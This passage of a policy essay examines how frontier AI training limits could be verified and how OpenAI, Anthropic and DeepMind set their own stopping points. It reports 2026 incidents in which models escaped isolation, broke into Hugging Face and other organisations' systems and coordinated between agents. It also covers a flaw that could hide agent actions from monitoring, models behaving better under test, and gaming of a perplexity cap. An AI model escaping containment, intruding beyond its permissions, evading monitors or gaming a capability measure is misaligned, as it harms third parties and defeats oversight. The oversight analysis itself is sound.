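If the developer writes its own rules, a proof shows only that it followed them. For the limit to be external, someone else must decide what the developer has to declare and what the rules must contain. Within one country, a regulator could do this. Between countries, governments would have to negotiate these requirements and turn a goal such as "no dangerous training" into something an inspector can check. Amodo's examples include using certain chips only for inference and training only with agreed code and data. A treaty could also cap the computing power used in a training run or require tests at set points, as some companies already do voluntarily.

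Nuclear inspectors check whether a country's declarations are both correct and complete, and an AI inspector needs to do the same. Repeating segments of training or verifying proofs would test whether a declaration is correct, while power sensors and an inventory of chips would help establish whether it is complete.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors repeat parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer would send the complete training record there, and the inspectors would work on site without removing the data. The two governments would have to agree on who builds the centre, supplies its chips and guards it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese co-authors, recommends that the two countries develop verification methods in a way that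 both can trust. It treats technical proofs as one approach alongside human oversight and infrastructure monitoring, and says that the methods vary in maturity.

Auditors may be available sooner, because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies these auditors check will also be their customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job, with its model, data and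 chip hours. They argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with 500,000 chips, 6% of the computing is equivalent to 30,000 chips, more than enough to fine-tune a large model in secret.

Negotiators may choose rules that are easy to check. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which would have required intrusive inspections, according to a War on the Rocks article on lessons for AI. The equivalent for AI would be to allow inference and ban training altogether. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on that option alone. Checking that training follows agreed limits is harder, but it would let some training continue. Under a complete ban, a developer that found a dangerous fault in its model couldn't retrain the model to fix it.

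## Frontier AI companies: stopping points during training and before release

No outside inspector yet checks how a company trains a *frontier model*, a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies themselves decide when to test such a model, stop training it and release it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the risks from these models. Following its own rules, OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in 2026.

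### Three stages at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into the stages of research, use by staff and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

OpenAI does not yet trust *alignment* (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm during research. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that staff can close any gaps. Software monitors everything these models produce. If it detects that a model has reached the internet, it should automatically alert the security team and stop the job.

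In the second stage, employees use the model for real work. It can now reach the internet, internal messages, the company's source code and parts of its infrastructure, so isolation no longer offers much protection. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easy its behaviour is to monitor. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see what the new model tends to do.

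Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a *system card*. Outsiders also test the most capable models at this stage, but by then OpenAI may have been using them in its own systems for some time.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document, sets how strong the safeguards must be. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model rated "Critical", for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

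OpenAI also wants a *safety case* for each large training run, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But it says the company is still working towards full safety cases of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

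### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

On 20 September, an agent working on a training task found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

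OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the escape route in two independent places and abandoned the training run. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the rewards in that run would already have penalised such an escape. This fits Besanson's argument that a penalty inside the learning process can't replace a hard limit.

In November OpenAI introduced *Control Room*, a central stop system for its research computers. OpenAI promises that it will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It stops the output where the computers generate it, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room itself breaks down, the output also stops. Knight Capital had no such system for its order router in 2012.

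The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. An agent that acts once every five seconds would take about 180 actions in the 15 minutes before an alert like September's, 1,800 in the next two and a half hours, and seven in the 35 seconds after a halt order. It is unclear how much of the delay in September came from deciding to stop and how much from carrying out the decision, which is the only part a faster switch would shorten.

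Control Room covers research. Once employees or customers use a model, OpenAI relies more on alignment, monitoring and *classifiers* (programs that detect dangerous requests and answers).

### A stage, a calendar or a threshold

OpenAI ties its main reviews to stages in a model's life cycle, while Anthropic relies more on reviews at regular intervals. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks.

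Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating AI research, the analysis is due within 30 days of that finding. The public could therefore learn of the danger a month after the company did, while staff were already using the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review before internal use.

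Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, on *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Early tests are meant to alert the company before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model does reach one, the company reviews a safety case before public release and, for models that could greatly speed up AI research, also before large-scale internal use.

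The three approaches overlap in practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that company policies tend to share conditions for halting development and a schedule for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the checks divide roughly as follows:

| Timing | OpenAI | Anthropic |
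|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Monitoring of all frontier model output in research and internal use | Automated monitoring of internal use, training and tests |
| At chosen points | Safety review before staff use; documentation before large training runs, as a goal | Review before staff use; Risk Report every three to six months |
| Before release | Further tests, a system card, and outside testing for the most capable models | A system card, and a risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable |

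The continuous checks examine what a model does but don't certify how each gradient step has changed its weights, so they can miss a fault that appears only in situations that training doesn't produce. The tests at chosen points are meant to find such faults, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations.

### When a released model changes

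The companies don't repeat the full assessment for each new version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the assessment of GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists a separate October update for two smaller models. Addenda save work when little has changed, but if each one mainly compares a model with its predecessor, small losses can add up over successive versions, as in bio-creep.

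In addition to its own Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reassesses its model reports at least every six months and revises them if further training or new integrations change the risk.

Anthropic's rule for when a separate analysis is required depends mostly on capability. If an update made Claude less likely to refuse dangerous requests but no more capable, the rule for public releases would not require a new analysis. A system card might mention the change, and the next Risk Report would have to cover the model, but that report could be up to six months away. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 would not have triggered the rule either.

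Customers also change models, by fine-tuning them or connecting them to their own tools, and the rule does not mention these changes. Guo and colleagues removed most of a small model's refusals with harmless examples, so a company can't assume that a customised model will still refuse what the original refused. Classifiers on the developer's servers provide better protection because they check requests and answers even if the weights have changed. But they cover only the dangers they were built for, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they don't work for a model that customers run on their own computers.

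### Did the limits hold?

Between July and September 2026, several companies disclosed that models had broken into real systems during tests or training. The most serious case began in early July at OpenAI. During an internal test of hacking skills, models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that agents meant to be separate also exchanged messages. OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible.

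OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure everything they could do. That is a reasonable way to measure danger, but it made isolation much more important. The isolation failed, and the agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to.

OpenAI then searched its records for other cases. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one case, an agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June, but the authorities didn't hear of it until September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

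Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and initially disclosed three incidents. An outside testing partner had misconfigured the isolation, so the models could reach the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to 北京商报, two affected companies had noticed nothing unusual until Anthropic told them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) counts a fourth case by 9 September. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they were doing. CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

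Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate understates how readily the models misbehave. In most of the runs, the model presumably could not reach a real system, so those runs are not evidence of what it would have done with access. A fairer rate would count only the runs in which the model had that access.

Isolation failed at several companies in one summer, and some of the failures went unnoticed for weeks or months. Monitoring worked better in September, when it caught the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop that should have followed failed. These incidents are not evidence that everyday products escape in this way.

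Both companies then paused some training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. Anthropic paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报.

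### Who outside the company can check?

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research learned more about these failures than any other outsiders, and they did so by invitation. They investigated the Hugging Face incident and, earlier in the year, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. In the pilot, they found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, Reuters reports. They had not verified the fixes, so the evidence for them is much weaker than the pilot's good evidence of the weaknesses.

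The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has unusually deep access to models. It tested two with their safeguards switched off and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so the result may overstate what they could do against a well-guarded company. The institute still believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

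That is an independent check on the company's own judgement, but the report appeared nearly three months after Astra's launch. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release, so it depends on the companies' cooperation, and probably will for some time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

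California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so the law explicitly covers some updates. A developer that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

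The developer still decides what the framework contains. California doesn't approve models before release or set general pass marks, but it can punish a company for breaking its own published promises. This makes the promises harder to ignore, although a company can reduce its risk of punishment by promising less.

The duty to report serious incidents is also narrow, mainly covering death, injury, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. If a model breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it. Lehane wants developers to be required to notify the victims promptly in such cases. OpenAI also supports Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

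The EU has stronger powers and may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", so a signatory can decide that testing isn't appropriate for its next model without breaking the agreement. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

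### A limit measured in perplexity

A company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the laboratories agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond each limit.

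This requires a common measure of ability. The one that OpenAI suggests, which The Next Web attributes to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are $N$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

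If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens of a text, its perplexity on that text is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity. For example, the laboratories might agree not to train any model below a perplexity of 4 on a certain set of texts until the model's safeguards have passed a review.

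Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that anyone with the model and the texts can calculate. It usually falls as developers train larger models on more data, so they could estimate in advance when a training run would reach the limit. An auditor might check the score without seeing the weights, using a proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT*.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

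These objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer whose model had reached the limit would have a strong incentive to use more of it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the chosen texts with little effect on its other abilities. Keeping the texts secret would make this harder, unless the developer made the model worse at predicting text in general.

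Perplexity also doesn't measure how a company uses a model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Ten thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. New tools or a longer memory can change what an agent can do without changing perplexity, so the limit would not cover many of the updates that matter.

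A perplexity floor might still be useful as an early trigger for other tests. If a model's perplexity fell below the floor, reviewers would look more closely, and separate tests of hacking, research and deception would determine whether training continued. A developer that avoided the trigger would still face those tests before release.

Any agreement between competitors to slow down could also be challenged under competition law. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have backed slower development, and TechSpot reports that their support helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Companies would face much less of this legal risk if a government set the limit.

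### Limits that a company can rewrite

The best argument for letting companies set limits is that they can act quickly. OpenAI could stop its most capable models without waiting for a court or a regulator. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Earlier that month, shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

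Companies also have information that outsiders lack. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met if AI has doubled the rate of progress. Estimating this requires internal records of experiments, computing power and staff time, and a regulator without those records could hardly apply the threshold.

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run a business that needs to sell it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee, approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, learn of the decision afterwards. Approval from both is required only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on rival models posing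 similar risks.

Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits important information from its public version. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

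The companies can also change the rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Its public record, kept up to date by Anthropic (2026), makes the changes easy to follow:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time between evaluations extended from three months to six, after one set was three days late | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
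| February 2026 | No promise to meet the required safeguards whatever rivals do; regular Risk Reports added | Looser limits, more disclosure |
| April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic explained that the extra days improved the late evaluations, and rushed tests can miss abilities. Still, the company missed a deadline and then doubled the time allowed. It also changed the security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it.

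The February rewrite went furthest. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a danger threshold only with the required safeguards in place. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea in 2023, this was the original point of such policies, because staff have an urgent reason to build protections once their company has declared that a model isn't safe without them.

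Anthropic now treats the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if others don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It does promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument for safety. Because competitors keep their work secret, it will rarely have such evidence.

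*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the policy institute GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to admit such constraints than to keep promises it won't honour. The researchers welcome the new reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Their first point is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also means conceding that the earlier limit would probably not have held under pressure, when it was needed.

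OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

A company could keep most of the advantage of speed if it could tighten its limits immediately but needed an outsider's consent to loosen them. Anthropic's trust comes closest to being such an outsider, but the board approves changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.
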